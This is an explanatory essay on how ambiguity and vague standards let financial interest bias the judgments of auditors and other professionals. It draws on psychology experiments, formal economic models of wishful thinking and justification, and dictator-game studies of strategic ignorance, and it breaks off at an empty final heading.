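# How ambiguity lets financial interest distort judgment

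## The claim that bias needs room for interpretation

An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's financial statements for investors, lenders and others who rely on them. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Suppose a customer owes the company £2 million and is six months late. The accounts must include an estimate of how much the customer will pay. Management would like a high estimate, and the auditor must decide whether to accept management's figure. Now suppose the same auditor, with the same fee at stake, counts the cash in a shop till. The cash has one correct total, and anyone who doubts the auditor's count can repeat it.

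Many researchers who study conflicts of interest expect the fee to bias the judgment about the debt far more than the count of the cash. The two tasks differ in latitude, the range of answers a person could reasonably defend given the standard and the evidence. The cash count has only one defensible answer, but the range for the debt may run from almost nothing to almost £2 million. An auditor can move a long way towards the client within that range without accepting an indefensible figure. The difference between that judgment and the one the same auditor would have made with no stake in the answer is a self-serving distortion.

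The decision researchers Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore made the claim in "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. They thought unconscious bias in honest accountants was a bigger problem than corrupt ones. According to a summary by Martin, a professor emeritus at the University of South Florida, the article identifies three structural features of auditing that feed this bias. The first is ambiguity: when information allows several readings, people tend to settle on the one that suits them. The second is attachment, since companies dismiss audit firms that deliver unfavourable audits. The third is approval. An auditor endorses or rejects figures that somebody else has drawn up, and people go along with a slanted judgment more readily than they would make one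 themselves.

Accounting leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Strategic Finance, a magazine for accountants, lists the allowance for doubtful debts and the timing of revenue recognition among the decisions that take considerable judgment. The 2002 article cited a yearly survey in which *Money* magazine gave 30 to 50 tax professionals the same hypothetical tax return and got a wide range of opinions. It also cited a survey in which 67 percent of audit partners reported negotiating over the accounts with at least half of their clients.

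The article expresses doubt that stricter accounting standards would help much, because it interprets the research as showing that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgment. If that is right, bias could require some ambiguity yet increase only weakly, or not at all, as ambiguity grows, whereas formal models try to derive a bias that grows with ambiguity. Halving the ambiguity in a rulebook would then do little to reduce bias, even if removing all of it would reduce bias a great deal.

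### Kunda's constraint

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of experiments by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), offers a reason why bias would need room for interpretation. Motivated reasoning means gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, often without noticing. Kunda argued that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". She proposed that a person who wants a conclusion to be true asks whether it is true, then searches memory for facts and rules that would support it. The search tends to succeed because people testing almost any hypothesis look mainly for instances that fit, and they do not notice that a different wish would have turned up different facts. But they are trying to build a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and they give the conclusion up if they cannot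 build one.

In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people's views shifted, but only so far. In a 1959 study, experimenters induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and a lot of fun. These people later rated the task 1.35 on average, on a scale that went up to 5. Their opinion had moved toward what they had said aloud but remained well short of it. In another experiment, Kunda and a colleague led a mostly extraverted group to think that introversion helps academic success. Members of the group then described themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts.

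A third study, by David Dunning and colleagues, comes closest to the auditor's position, although it involved self-regard rather than money. People were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, than on traits with only one. When the experimenters supplied a specific definition of each ambiguous trait and changed nothing else, this bias shrank.

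Kunda called the case for her mechanism "by no means ironclad". Most of the evidence that people search their memories in a biased way is indirect, and the limit on how far their opinions shift might reflect a compromise between wanting a new opinion and wanting to keep the old one.

An auditor who hoped to approve the accounts could recall that the late customer also paid late last year, but in full, and that its order book is growing. An auditor who hoped to reject them could just as easily recall that two of the customer's rivals have gone bust. Neither could recall anything similar about the cash in the till. Kunda cites evidence that asking people to be fair does little to prevent this bias. Readers who judged research too harshly when it contradicted their views kept doing so after experimenters told them to be objective. They stopped only when asked how they would have judged the same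 study with the opposite result.

### Four sources of latitude

A standard is vague when it does not settle what counts as meeting it. For example, a lease may require the tenant to leave the flat "reasonably clean". The landlord and tenant both see the grease behind the cooker and agree on the facts, and an independent adjudicator will decide the dispute. The only open question is whether a flat in that condition counts as reasonably clean.

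Uncertain evidence fits more than one answer even when the criterion is clear. In tennis, a ball that touches the line is in, but a fast serve is hard to see, and two honest players at opposite ends of the court can disagree about where it landed. A camera on the line can settle the disagreement within seconds.

Slow feedback keeps the range of reasonable answers wide for longer, though it doesn't widen the range at the time of the judgment. A forecaster who predicts rain tomorrow and a builder who says that a damp-proof layer will last thirty years may be equally unsure. The forecaster and everyone who listened will know by the next evening whether the prediction was right. The builder may have retired before the wall gets wet, and in the meantime nobody corrects the builder's habit of optimism.

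Discretion is the authority to decide a case by one's own judgment, without a rule that fixes the result. For example, a librarian may have discretion to waive the fine on a book that is nine days overdue. The due date and the daily fine are both clear, but the librarian can still choose whether to charge the fine.

"Ambiguity" is the general word for both vague standards and uncertain evidence, though economists often reserve it for cases in which the probabilities are unknown. The doubtful debt has all four sources of latitude. Accountants can disagree about how likely repayment has to be, the evidence about the customer's finances is mixed, the auditor signs before anyone knows whether the customer will pay, and the partner in charge makes the decision. This combination is realistic, but it makes research harder, because someone who sees the auditor favor the client can't tell which of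 the four sources made that possible.

An answer is checkable if someone with no financial stake in it can test it against an agreed criterion soon enough to matter. A cash count meets all three conditions. A the claim that a damp-proof layer works misses only one, because it can't be tested soon enough. The claim that a flat is clean also misses only one, because there is no agreed criterion for "clean". A second opinion from the auditor's business partner would not count as a check, because the partner shares the fee.

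### Sincere distortion and knowing dishonesty

An auditor who approves an inflated figure may believe it or may know it is wrong. Bazerman, Loewenstein and a co-author made this distinction in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997. They argued that professional codes assume auditors form unbiased judgments and are tempted only when reporting them. In their view, the problem starts earlier, while auditors are forming those judgments, though they accepted that some deliberate misreporting also occurs. The distinction matters for remedies because penalties and appeals to conscience may deter lying but have little effect on auditors who think they are already being honest.

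Ambiguity makes both sincere and dishonest bias easier. A sincere auditor can find reasons for a favorable figure that a neutral observer would accept. A dishonest auditor is harder to catch, because a reviewer cannot show that a figure at the optimistic end of a defensible range is wrong, let alone that the auditor knew it was. So even solid evidence that bias grows with ambiguity does not show which kind of bias has grown.

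Data from working professionals are hard to interpret for this reason, among others. The American stock market fell in 2000, with the NASDAQ index down 41 percent, yet 99 percent of brokerage analysts' recommendations stayed at "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, takes the 99 percent figure from a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The analysts' employers wanted business from the companies the analysts were rating. The figure is consistent with analysts having talked themselves into optimism, with analysts having known better, and with banks having hired optimists in the first place. Auditing has the same selection problem, since a client can shop for a lenient firm.

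At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove intentional corruption among auditors. Industry lobbyists and the heads of the big firms answered that nobody had shown that selling consulting work to audit clients had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that if the bias is unconscious, no auditor will write such a memo. That is fair, but an unbiased auditor would not write one either, so the lack of a memo cannot show whether auditors are unconsciously biased. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns that claims of motivated thinking are circular when the only evidence that someone held a belief because it was useful is that the belief was useful.

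Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. Some hold that people deceive themselves intentionally. Others, most prominently Alfred Mele, hold that a desire can skew how people handle evidence without any intention to be fooled. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a persistent problem for Mele's side, which is that people want many things to be true but develop biased beliefs about only some of them. Mele answers that people weigh the consequences of the two possible mistakes. On that view, an auditor who wrongly rejects the client's figure immediately faces an angry client and perhaps a lost contract, while the consequences of wrongly accepting it are distant and may never arrive.

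### Moral seduction and the objection to it

In 2006, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Moore, Bazerman and a fourth author explained how respectable professionals come to approve indefensible accounts. They call the process moral seduction, in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most people under them never notice. In their illustration, an auditor allows a practice that the rules barely permit. A year later, needing to justify that decision, the auditor ignores a slight violation by the client. In the third year, the auditor endorses accounting that plainly breaks the rules, to avoid admitting the first two errors and in the hope that the client will fix the problem. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together to cover it up.

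They offer this four-year sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, could have signed off on Enron's books, not as a record of those audits. The auditor in the sequence starts out sincere and ends up committing fraud. Ambiguity also has a narrower role here than in the 2002 article. It is needed for the borderline call that starts the slide, but by the third year the rules are clear, and the auditor is breaking them because of the earlier commitments.

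The opposing view is that professionals who serve a financial interest do so knowingly. Economic models of auditing assume that the auditor chooses whether to carry out an honest audit or collude with the managers. Some of the scandals seem to fit this view. American regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. On the Enron account, Andersen's leaders overruled recommendations from the firm's internal professional standards group. They had at least heard the other side, so simple unawareness is hard to accept as an explanation. The law also recognizes a state between knowing and being unaware. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, the judge in the Enron trial told jurors they could infer knowledge of a fact if a defendant had "deliberately blinded himself"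 to it.

An experiment can test whether people believe their own biased judgments by paying them to be accurate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 people into groups of four, as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent advising each. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters saw, and earned $3 extra if it came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. If the agents had only been pretending in front of their clients, the slant should have disappeared from these private valuations, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents recognised some bias, rating their role's effect on them at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But buyers' agents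 thought it had lowered their valuation by only $0.13 million, when they were $4.2 million below the professors.

This is evidence against the pure version of the objection, although $3 is only a small incentive to think hard. The study also gives reason to doubt that money in particular is to blame. Agents on a flat fee leaned towards their clients too, and tying pay to the client's result made no significant difference to the private valuations. In these results, taking a side mattered more than having pay tied to the outcome, but with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

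The same paper contains the test on professionals that *Paper's findings not new to profession*, in Accounting Today, had described as the proof behind the 2002 article. The researchers gave 139 working auditors five hypothetical cases, telling half of them that the company had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those working for the investor. The difference appeared even though the auditors had reason to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Andersen, which had just shut down in disgrace. But the researchers had picked all five cases because the accounting rules gave no clear answer to them. Without a clear-cut case for comparison, the results don't show whether the auditors would have been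 less biased if the rules had been plain.

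## Why a wider range of defensible answers allows more bias

Two economic models predict how bias changes as the room for interpretation shrinks. In the belief-shift model, people convince themselves of a convenient estimate. The less the evidence settles the question, the further they can move their estimate before it feels implausible. In the justification model, people choose the option they like best among those that some respectable person would choose. Bias requires room for interpretation in both models, but their predictions differ when only part of that room is removed.

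### An estimate that moves towards the payoff

Suppose an auditor has to estimate how much a bank will lose on a group of bad loans. Someone with no stake who read the same files would expect a loss of £10 million. Their uncertainty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of s million pounds. If s is 1, there are about two chances in three that the loss will fall between £9 million and £11 million. If s is 2, that range widens to between £8 million and £12 million.

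The auditor hopes for a small loss, because the bank's managers would then be happy to renew the contract. Let b be the number of millions by which the auditor's estimate falls below £10 million. Each million of shift is worth w to the auditor in peace of mind. But the shift also has a mental cost, because the auditor has to believe something that fits the files less well. The cost is k times b², divided by 2s², where k measures how hard the auditor finds it to believe implausible things. The net benefit is

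w b − k b² / (2s²)

As b grows, the benefit rises at the constant rate w. The cost rises at the rate k b / s², which starts at zero and keeps growing. The auditor does best where the two rates are equal, at w = k b / s², which gives

b = w s² / k

Setting w/k at 0.5, purely for illustration, gives these shifts:

| Uncertainty s (£m) | Shift b (£m) | Auditor's estimate (£m) | Shift in standard deviations |
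|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 9.995 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Doubling the uncertainty, s, quadruples the shift in the auditor's estimate. The auditor's penalty for moving the estimate by £1 million falls from k/2 when s is 1 to k/8 when s is 2. When s is 0.1, as it might be for a task closer to counting cash, the auditor moves the estimate by only £5,000.

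### Where the mental cost comes from

The cost formula comes from *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019), which treats belief as a choice. People enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so they gain by believing that those outcomes are likely, but there is a cost to believing something different from what an objective observer would believe. The cost is k times the relative entropy between the two beliefs, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

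The relative entropy is the average, weighted by the auditor's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the auditor's probability to the neutral observer's for each possible loss. For two bell curves of equal width s whose centres are b million apart, the logarithm at a loss z million below the neutral centre is (2bz − b²) / (2s²). The auditor expects z to equal b on average, so the relative entropy is (2b² − b²) / (2s²), or b² / (2s²).

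Caplin and Leahy chose this measure because it reflects how easily evidence could show that the convenient belief is false. A belief is easier to hold if experience does not plainly contradict it. They also suggest another interpretation, in which experts disagree and a person chooses which one to believe, but an expert is harder to believe the further their view is from mainstream opinion. The auditor's position is similar, since wide disagreement among experts is one reason many figures are defensible.

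The auditor in the example could only shift the bell curve, but this restriction doesn't affect the result. A person free to choose any belief does best by multiplying the neutral probability of each outcome by e raised to the power of (payoff / k), then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Caplin and Leahy proved this for a finite list of outcomes, and Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, extended it to continuous quantities such as sums of money. If the neutral belief is a bell curve and the payoff changes at a constant rate with the loss, the chosen belief is a bell curve of the same width, shifted by w s² / k.

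The same rule covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a late customer will pay. Suppose the auditor is better off by 2k if the customer pays than if the customer defaults, the value Caplin and Leahy use in their illustration. An auditor who would otherwise give payment a 50 percent chance then gives it 88 percent. The largest increase is from 27 percent to 73 percent. But an estimate of 1 percent rises only to 7 percent, 99 percent hardly changes, and zero stays at zero.

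### The payoff as an extra piece of evidence

The economist Guy Mayraz had reached the formula earlier, without assuming that anyone chooses beliefs. Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, made people's beliefs depend on how each outcome would affect them. Three years later Mayraz (2011), in a revised *Priors and Desires*, derived the exponential rule from four assumptions:

- Wishes cannot make an impossible event seem possible, or a possible one impossible.
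- Only differences in payoff matter, so adding the same amount to every outcome changes nothing.
- Changing the payoff of one outcome does not alter the relative odds of the others.
- Small changes in payoff have small effects on belief.

If there are at least three possible events, no other rule satisfies all four. Mayraz also proved the shift formula for the bell curve, using a single number where this section uses 1/k.

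Mayraz pointed out that the rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, with the payoff in place of the evidence. The auditor's hopes act like an extra document in the file, reporting that the loss is small. This document makes little difference when the others are precise but carries a lot of weight when they are vague, which is why the shift grows with s². A change in someone's interests can therefore change their beliefs even when they have learned nothing new. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse after betting on it than before.

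In older models, the harm from wishful thinking comes instead from the bad decisions it leads to. In a 1982 model by Akerlof and Dickens, as Caplin and Leahy describe it, a worker in a dangerous industry plays down the risk of an accident to feel less afraid, and may then go without safety equipment. Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 model extends this to a whole life. People choose their starting beliefs before making any decisions, and weigh the pleasure of optimism against the harm from their mistaken decisions. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 model, people have another reason to distort their beliefs, because confidence can help them reach their goals.

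In this simple model, bias grows with uncertainty only because implausible beliefs are hard to hold. Suppose instead that the bank auditor finds implausible beliefs no harder to hold than plausible ones, but faces a penalty that grows with the square of the error in the estimate. The part of the expected penalty that comes from bias can be written as c b² / 2, where c sets the size of the penalty. The best shift is then w / c, which does not depend on s. Wanting to keep the penalty small is therefore not enough to make bias grow with uncertainty.

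The costs also lead to different advice. If people limit their bias because mistakes have serious consequences, raising the stakes should reduce it. In Mayraz's model, higher stakes help only if they lead people to collect better information and so reduce s. Augias and Barreto cite a 2019 experiment by Coutts as evidence for the mental cost. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022) reports more wishful thinking when visual evidence was more ambiguous.

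### Limits of the shift formula

The formula puts no upper limit on the shift. If s reached 4 in the loan example, the auditor would expect a loss of only £2 million and would have to put the chance of a negative loss at almost one in three. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation only when the shift is modest.

Some kinds of uncertainty leave little room for bias. A coin toss is hard to predict, but Caplin and Leahy expect little wishful thinking about it among people who know the coin is fair. They expect more when people are unsure whether the coin is fair. A forecaster may likewise face an unpredictable outcome but have very little latitude in estimating its probability, so s has to measure how much honest people could disagree about the answer.

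The exact form of the prediction also depends on the cost function. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2023) allows people to assign zero probability to an unwanted outcome, which the relative-entropy cost never does. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) uses costs with a threshold. The s² in the formula is therefore much less certain than the general idea that people more easily believe what the evidence does not contradict.

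The direction of the bias is also an assumption. Caplin and Leahy took the cost from Hansen and Sargent, who used it to model cautious people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Mayraz's single number can also be negative, in which case it describes a pessimist. A pessimistic auditor would overestimate the loss, and by more when the files were vague.

### Choosing among respectable excuses

The belief-shift model suits uncertain evidence better than vague standards. The model in Ridout's *A Model of Justification* (2020) suits vague standards because it does not require people to believe anything false.

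The person in Ridout's model has a true ranking of the options, which they would follow if they never had to justify themselves. They also have in mind a set of respectable rankings, which are those a good and reasonable person might hold. From the set of available options, A, they consider only those that at least one respectable ranking puts first among the options in A. These options form the set M(A), and the person chooses the one that comes highest in their true ranking.

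Ridout illustrates the model with a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues. People chose between two rooms showing films, one empty and the other with a person in a wheelchair sitting in it. They typically chose the empty room when the films were different, but not when both rooms showed the same film.

Ridout imagines a single person who faces three versions of the choice:

- Offered film 1 alone or film 2 alone, they choose film 1.
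- Offered film 1 alone or film 1 with the stranger, they sit with the stranger.
- Offered film 1 with the stranger or film 2 alone, they choose film 2 alone.

These choices go round in a circle, so no single ranking of the three options can explain them. The justification model can. The person's true ranking is film 1 alone, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. But they think that no decent person would choose a room just to avoid someone in a wheelchair, so every respectable ranking must put film 1 with the stranger above film 1 alone. Three rankings pass this test:

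1. Film 1 with the stranger, film 1 alone, film 2 alone.
2. Film 1 with the stranger, film 2 alone, film 1 alone.
3. Film 2 alone, film 1 with the stranger, film 1 alone.

When both rooms show film 1, all three rankings put the stranger's room first, so the person has no excuse for choosing the empty room. When the empty room shows film 2, the person can use the third ranking as an excuse, because a decent person might simply prefer film 2. They then choose film 2 to avoid the stranger, even though they would rather watch film 1. If all three options were available, they would still choose film 2 alone, because no respectable ranking puts film 1 alone at the top.

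The circle is Ridout's construction, since the experiment offered people only two rooms at a time. But the model does rule out some behaviour. If no respectable person would put an option first, removing it must leave the choice unchanged. An experimenter could test this with as few as three options.

A single excuse also has to justify the choice over every alternative. Ridout gives the example of a person dividing $30 that they earned with two partners, the first of whom earned more than this person and the second less. The person would most like to keep $12 and give $12 to the first partner and $6 to the second. If the only alternative is a 10–14–6 split, they can keep the $12 by saying that they care about equality. If the only alternative is an equal split, they can keep it by saying that good work deserves a reward. But if both alternatives are available, someone who cared about equality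 would choose the equal split, and someone who cared about reward would choose 10–14–6. The person no longer has a respectable reason to choose the $12 split, so they settle for $10. In an earlier model by Cherepanov and colleagues, which Ridout describes as the closest to hers, the person could use a different excuse against each alternative and keep the $12.

### What a vaguer standard adds

A vaguer standard makes more ways of ranking the options defensible, so more options rank first in at least one of them. Suppose the bank can estimate its loan losses in four ways. A five-year average gives £10 million, a three-year average gives £9 million, last year's losses give £7 million, and the managers' forecast is £4 million. The auditor would like the lowest figure available.

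If the rulebook requires a five-year average, every respectable accountant prefers £10 million and the auditor has to accept it. If it requires only "a reasonable period of past experience", a respectable accountant could prefer any of the three figures based on past losses, and the auditor chooses £7 million. No respectable accountant would prefer the managers' forecast of £4 million, so the auditor does not choose it even under the vaguer rule.

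Now suppose the regulator bans three-year averages. The rules are more precise, but the auditor still uses last year's losses, so the estimate stays at £7 million. A ban on single-year figures would have raised it to £9 million. In the justification model, a tighter standard has an effect only if it removes the excuse people are using.

Requiring consistency across decisions is another way to remove excuses without rewriting the standard. Ridout notes that people who make several decisions together may feel that they have to justify all of them in the same way. If an auditor had to apply one method to every bank, or to the same bank every year, the method that lowered one estimate would sometimes raise another.

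### Where the predictions differ

In the belief-shift model, even a small improvement in the evidence reduces bias, and the first improvements reduce it most. With w/k at 0.5, cutting s from 2 to 1 removes £1.5 million of bias, and cutting it from 1 to zero removes the remaining £0.5 million.

The justification model predicts the opposite for a decision to approve or reject. If five readings of a rule would allow an auditor to approve a client's accounts, a regulator could rule out four of them without changing the decision. The bias would disappear only when the regulator ruled out the fifth too. With several figures to choose from, as in the loan example, bias can instead fall in steps. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's view that very little ambiguity is enough to bias an audit fits the justification model better than the belief-shift model.

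The size of the payoff matters in only one of the models, where doubling w doubles the shift in the auditor's estimate. In Ridout's model only the order of the options matters, so a £10 bonus and a £10,000 bonus have the same effect if they put the same option at the top of the auditor's true ranking. That seems too simple, and the model also treats a weak excuse and a strong one as equally good, provided both are respectable. It does not explain how people come to think of a ranking as respectable.

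The models are harder to tell apart with data than their contrast suggests. Auditors may disagree about which readings are respectable, so as a regulator rules out one reading after another, each auditor would stop giving biased judgments at a different point. The average bias of a large group could then decline smoothly even if each member stopped abruptly. Researchers would therefore need to follow the same people as the ambiguity fell. The agents who still gave slanted valuations even when they were paid for accuracy and only the experimenters would see the results behaved more like people whose beliefs had shifted than like people looking for an excuse. But Ridout draws support from experiments in which people switch between criteria, such as education and experience when hiring.

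### Detection by other people

The shift formula leaves out regulators, reviewers and courts. Suppose a reviewer will eventually learn the bank's actual loss and impose the penalty on squared errors described earlier, in addition to the auditor's mental burden. The best shift is then w s² / (k + c s²). With w/k still at 0.5 and c/k at 0.25, the auditor moves by £0.4 million when s is 1 and by £1 million when s is 2, compared with £0.5 million and £2 million without the reviewer. The shift never exceeds £2 million, however vague the files become. This limit depends on the reviewer learning the actual loss. A reviewer who has only the same vague files will find a biased estimate harder to challenge as s grows, while the auditor will find it easier to believe.

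Larger penalties can even backfire in Mayraz's model, which he applies to criminals. The longer the sentence criminals face, the more they want to avoid capture, and this wish makes capture seem less likely to them. Suppose the true chance of capture is 20 percent. If the punishment is as bad as a loss of k, criminals put the chance at about 8 percent. If it is twice as bad, they put the chance at about 3 percent, so the punishment they expect on average falls. Catching more criminals does not have this drawback. The result assumes that criminals know how severe the sentence will be and can fool themselves only about the chance of capture. It applies to people already committing crimes.

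Ridout's model includes other people's opinions, but not the chance of being caught or the size of a penalty. Pressure from observers reduces the number of excuses a person feels able to use, but doesn't change their true ranking. Someone who avoids the stranger when the stranger can't see them choose might sit with the stranger when watched, because they no longer expect a liking for film 2 to sound convincing. An observer makes no difference if the person thinks the observer would accept the excuse.

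## Moral wiggle room: choosing not to know

An auditor with doubts about a £2 million debt could phone the customer's other suppliers and ask whether they are getting paid. If they are not, a generous estimate becomes hard to defend, but it stays defensible if the auditor never phones, because the file remains vague. Researchers call it strategic ignorance when people decline freely available information because it might make the profitable choice hard to justify. In the belief-shift and justification models, the auditor already has the evidence, whereas here the auditor avoids collecting some of it.

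Most experiments on strategic ignorance use a laboratory game about sharing money with a stranger. Experimenters can add or remove an excuse and count how many people use it, although the players don't audit or estimate anything.

### The 2007 experiment

In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) decides how much money they and another person (the recipient) each get, and the recipient has to accept the decision. Dictators often give up money to treat the recipient fairly. Many researchers concluded that people have a taste for fairness, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

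Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people give partly because keeping the money would look bad. In their experiment, each dictator chose between options A and B. Option A always paid the dictator a dollar more, but its effect on the recipient depended on which of two payoff tables applied.

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests align |
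|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline, where interests always conflicted and everyone knew it, 74 percent of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more.

In the hidden-information treatment, the two tables were equally likely and dictators could see only their own payoffs. They could click a button, at no charge, to find out which table applied, but 44 percent chose without clicking. In the pairs whose interests conflicted, the share of dictators choosing B fell to 37 percent. All the dictators in those pairs who had not clicked chose A, while 75 percent of those who had clicked chose B, almost the same share as in the baseline.

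In the plausible-deniability treatment, the payoffs stayed visible, but the recipient could not know whether the dictator had made the choice. In the multiple-dictator treatment, two dictators shared one recipient, who got $1 only if both chose A, so either dictator could secure the fair outcome alone. Dana and colleagues found that dictators were significantly less generous in these treatments than in the baseline. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* concludes that many people were fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others. Moral wiggle room means features of a situation that let a person act selfishly without appearing selfish.

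### What a selfish choice reveals

Choosing A in the baseline shows both the dictator and the recipient that the dictator values $1 for themselves above $4 for a stranger.

The same choice means much less when the dictator has not clicked. Because the two tables are equally likely, the recipient can expect $3 on average from either option. Option A also gives the dictator an extra dollar, so even a generous person would have good reason to choose it. In Ridout's justification model, the question marks give the dictator a respectable reason to choose the option they wanted anyway. The dictator doesn't have to believe anything false, because the odds really are even.

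The revealing decision is now whether to click. Clicking and then choosing whichever option gives the recipient $5 raises the recipient's average payoff from $3 to $5, and costs the dictator only 50 cents on average because their interests conflict half the time. Someone who would have been fair in the baseline should therefore click. But people also skip the button because they are in a hurry or did not read the instructions. An observer who sees a dictator choose A without clicking cannot tell why, and the dictator may not examine their own reasons closely.

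Plausible deniability protects dictators in a different way. Suppose a computer makes half of the choices by tossing a coin, and dictators choose A 26 percent of the time when the choice is theirs. A recipient who gets $1 should then put the chance that the dictator was responsible at about one in three. This uncertainty protects the dictator's social image, which is how they appear to others. Hidden information can protect both social image and self-image, but plausible deniability doesn't protect self-image because a dictator who chose A knows it.

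### A double-blind replication

Clicking the button was free, but it took a little effort and delayed the payoff. People also tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and participants in the 2007 experiment could stay ignorant just by not clicking. Any of these could have kept people from clicking even if they did not want an excuse.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders. They recruited 54 students at Emory University. Each dictator in the hidden-information treatment had to open either a folder labelled for revealing the recipient's payoffs or one labelled for not revealing them, so knowing and not knowing took the same effort and time. The experiment was also double-blind. Dictators took their pay from an envelope in private and left the rest for the recipient, so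 neither recipients nor experimenters could learn who had chosen what.

| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Fair choices, payoffs shown | 74% | 78% |
| Dictators who stayed ignorant | 44% | 53% |
| Fair choices, payoffs hidden | 37% | 22% |
| Fair choices among those who looked | 75% | 40% |

The fair choices in the table all come from pairs with conflicting interests. The replication supports the original result, but its percentages fit groups of only nine dictators each. Larson and Capra report a p-value of 0.028 for the fall in fair choices. With groups of nine, that is the one-sided value, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06.

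Most of the dictators who looked still chose A, unlike in the 2007 experiment. Larson and Capra speculate that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient wouldn't know whether they had looked. The recipients had a fair idea of why a dictator might choose not to look. Asked why a dictator would open the folder that kept the payoffs hidden, one recipient suggested that the aim was "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

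### Excuse-seeking and inattention

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of the effect's size, combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of this experiment. About 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. Writing for SPSP, a professional society of social psychologists, Vu describes this as a fall from 55 percent to 39 percent.

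The fall in fair choices doesn't show that people were looking for an excuse, since people who overlooked the button would also tend to choose the larger sum for themselves. If a random 40 percent of dictators overlooked it and those dictators all chose A, fair choices would drop from 55 percent to 33 percent, a larger drop than the one observed.

Vu and colleagues therefore looked at the people who did click, and found that they were 7 percentage points more likely to be fair than people who were shown the payoffs from the start. If distraction or confusion were the only reason for not clicking, generous and selfish people would be equally likely to click, and the two groups would be fair about equally often. Vu and colleagues infer that the people who clicked sought the information in order to help their partner, and that some of the others stayed ignorant because they wanted an excuse.

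The first inference is stronger than the second. Someone who intends to take the $6 regardless has no use for the information and may skip the button out of indifference. Out of 100 dictators, about 55 would choose fairly if shown the payoffs. When the payoffs are hidden, about 60 click to reveal them, and 62 percent of those, or 37 people, choose fairly. If clicking doesn't itself change how generous people are, about 18 of the 55 fair dictators must have stayed ignorant, along with 22 of the 45 selfish ones. The 18 may all have wanted an excuse. But if 33 people had overlooked the button at random, about 18 of them would also have been fair dictators. Adding seven selfish people who skipped it out of indifference would bring the total to 40, so the same result could occur even if nobody wanted an excuse.

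Other experiments change the value of the excuse directly. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews several of them. In studies by Grossman, alone and with van der Weele, people who were uninformed by default readily got the information when ignorance could no longer excuse a selfish choice. Inattention alone would not produce that pattern. Other experimenters found that people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which is hard to explain by indifference. Exley and Kessler (2023) created a control condition that removed image concerns but kept the rest of the decision the same. They found that image concerns explained some of the avoidance, but that inattention and other factors also played a large part.

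Other evidence also points to confusion. In the 2007 experiment, a tenth of the dictators who clicked and found that interests aligned still chose B, which cost them $1 and the recipient $4. Grossman and Hua argue that limited memory or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable portion of ignorance, citing among other work Moradi and Nesterov's *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted* (2018), whose subtitle calls information avoidance "myopic". A short-sighted dictator may take the visible $6 without thinking ahead to how the information could be used. Momsen and Ohndorf (2023), however, argue that inattention cannot explain all of the ignorance.

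People can give relevant information less attention than usual because they want to avoid it. Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues call this willful inattention in their paper *Willful inattention*. An auditor, for example, can open every document in a file but skim the worrying ones. Orquin and colleagues warn that measures to reduce willful inattention may discourage people from seeking information in the first place, and that measures to encourage seeking may make the inattention worse.

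### Disputes over the concept

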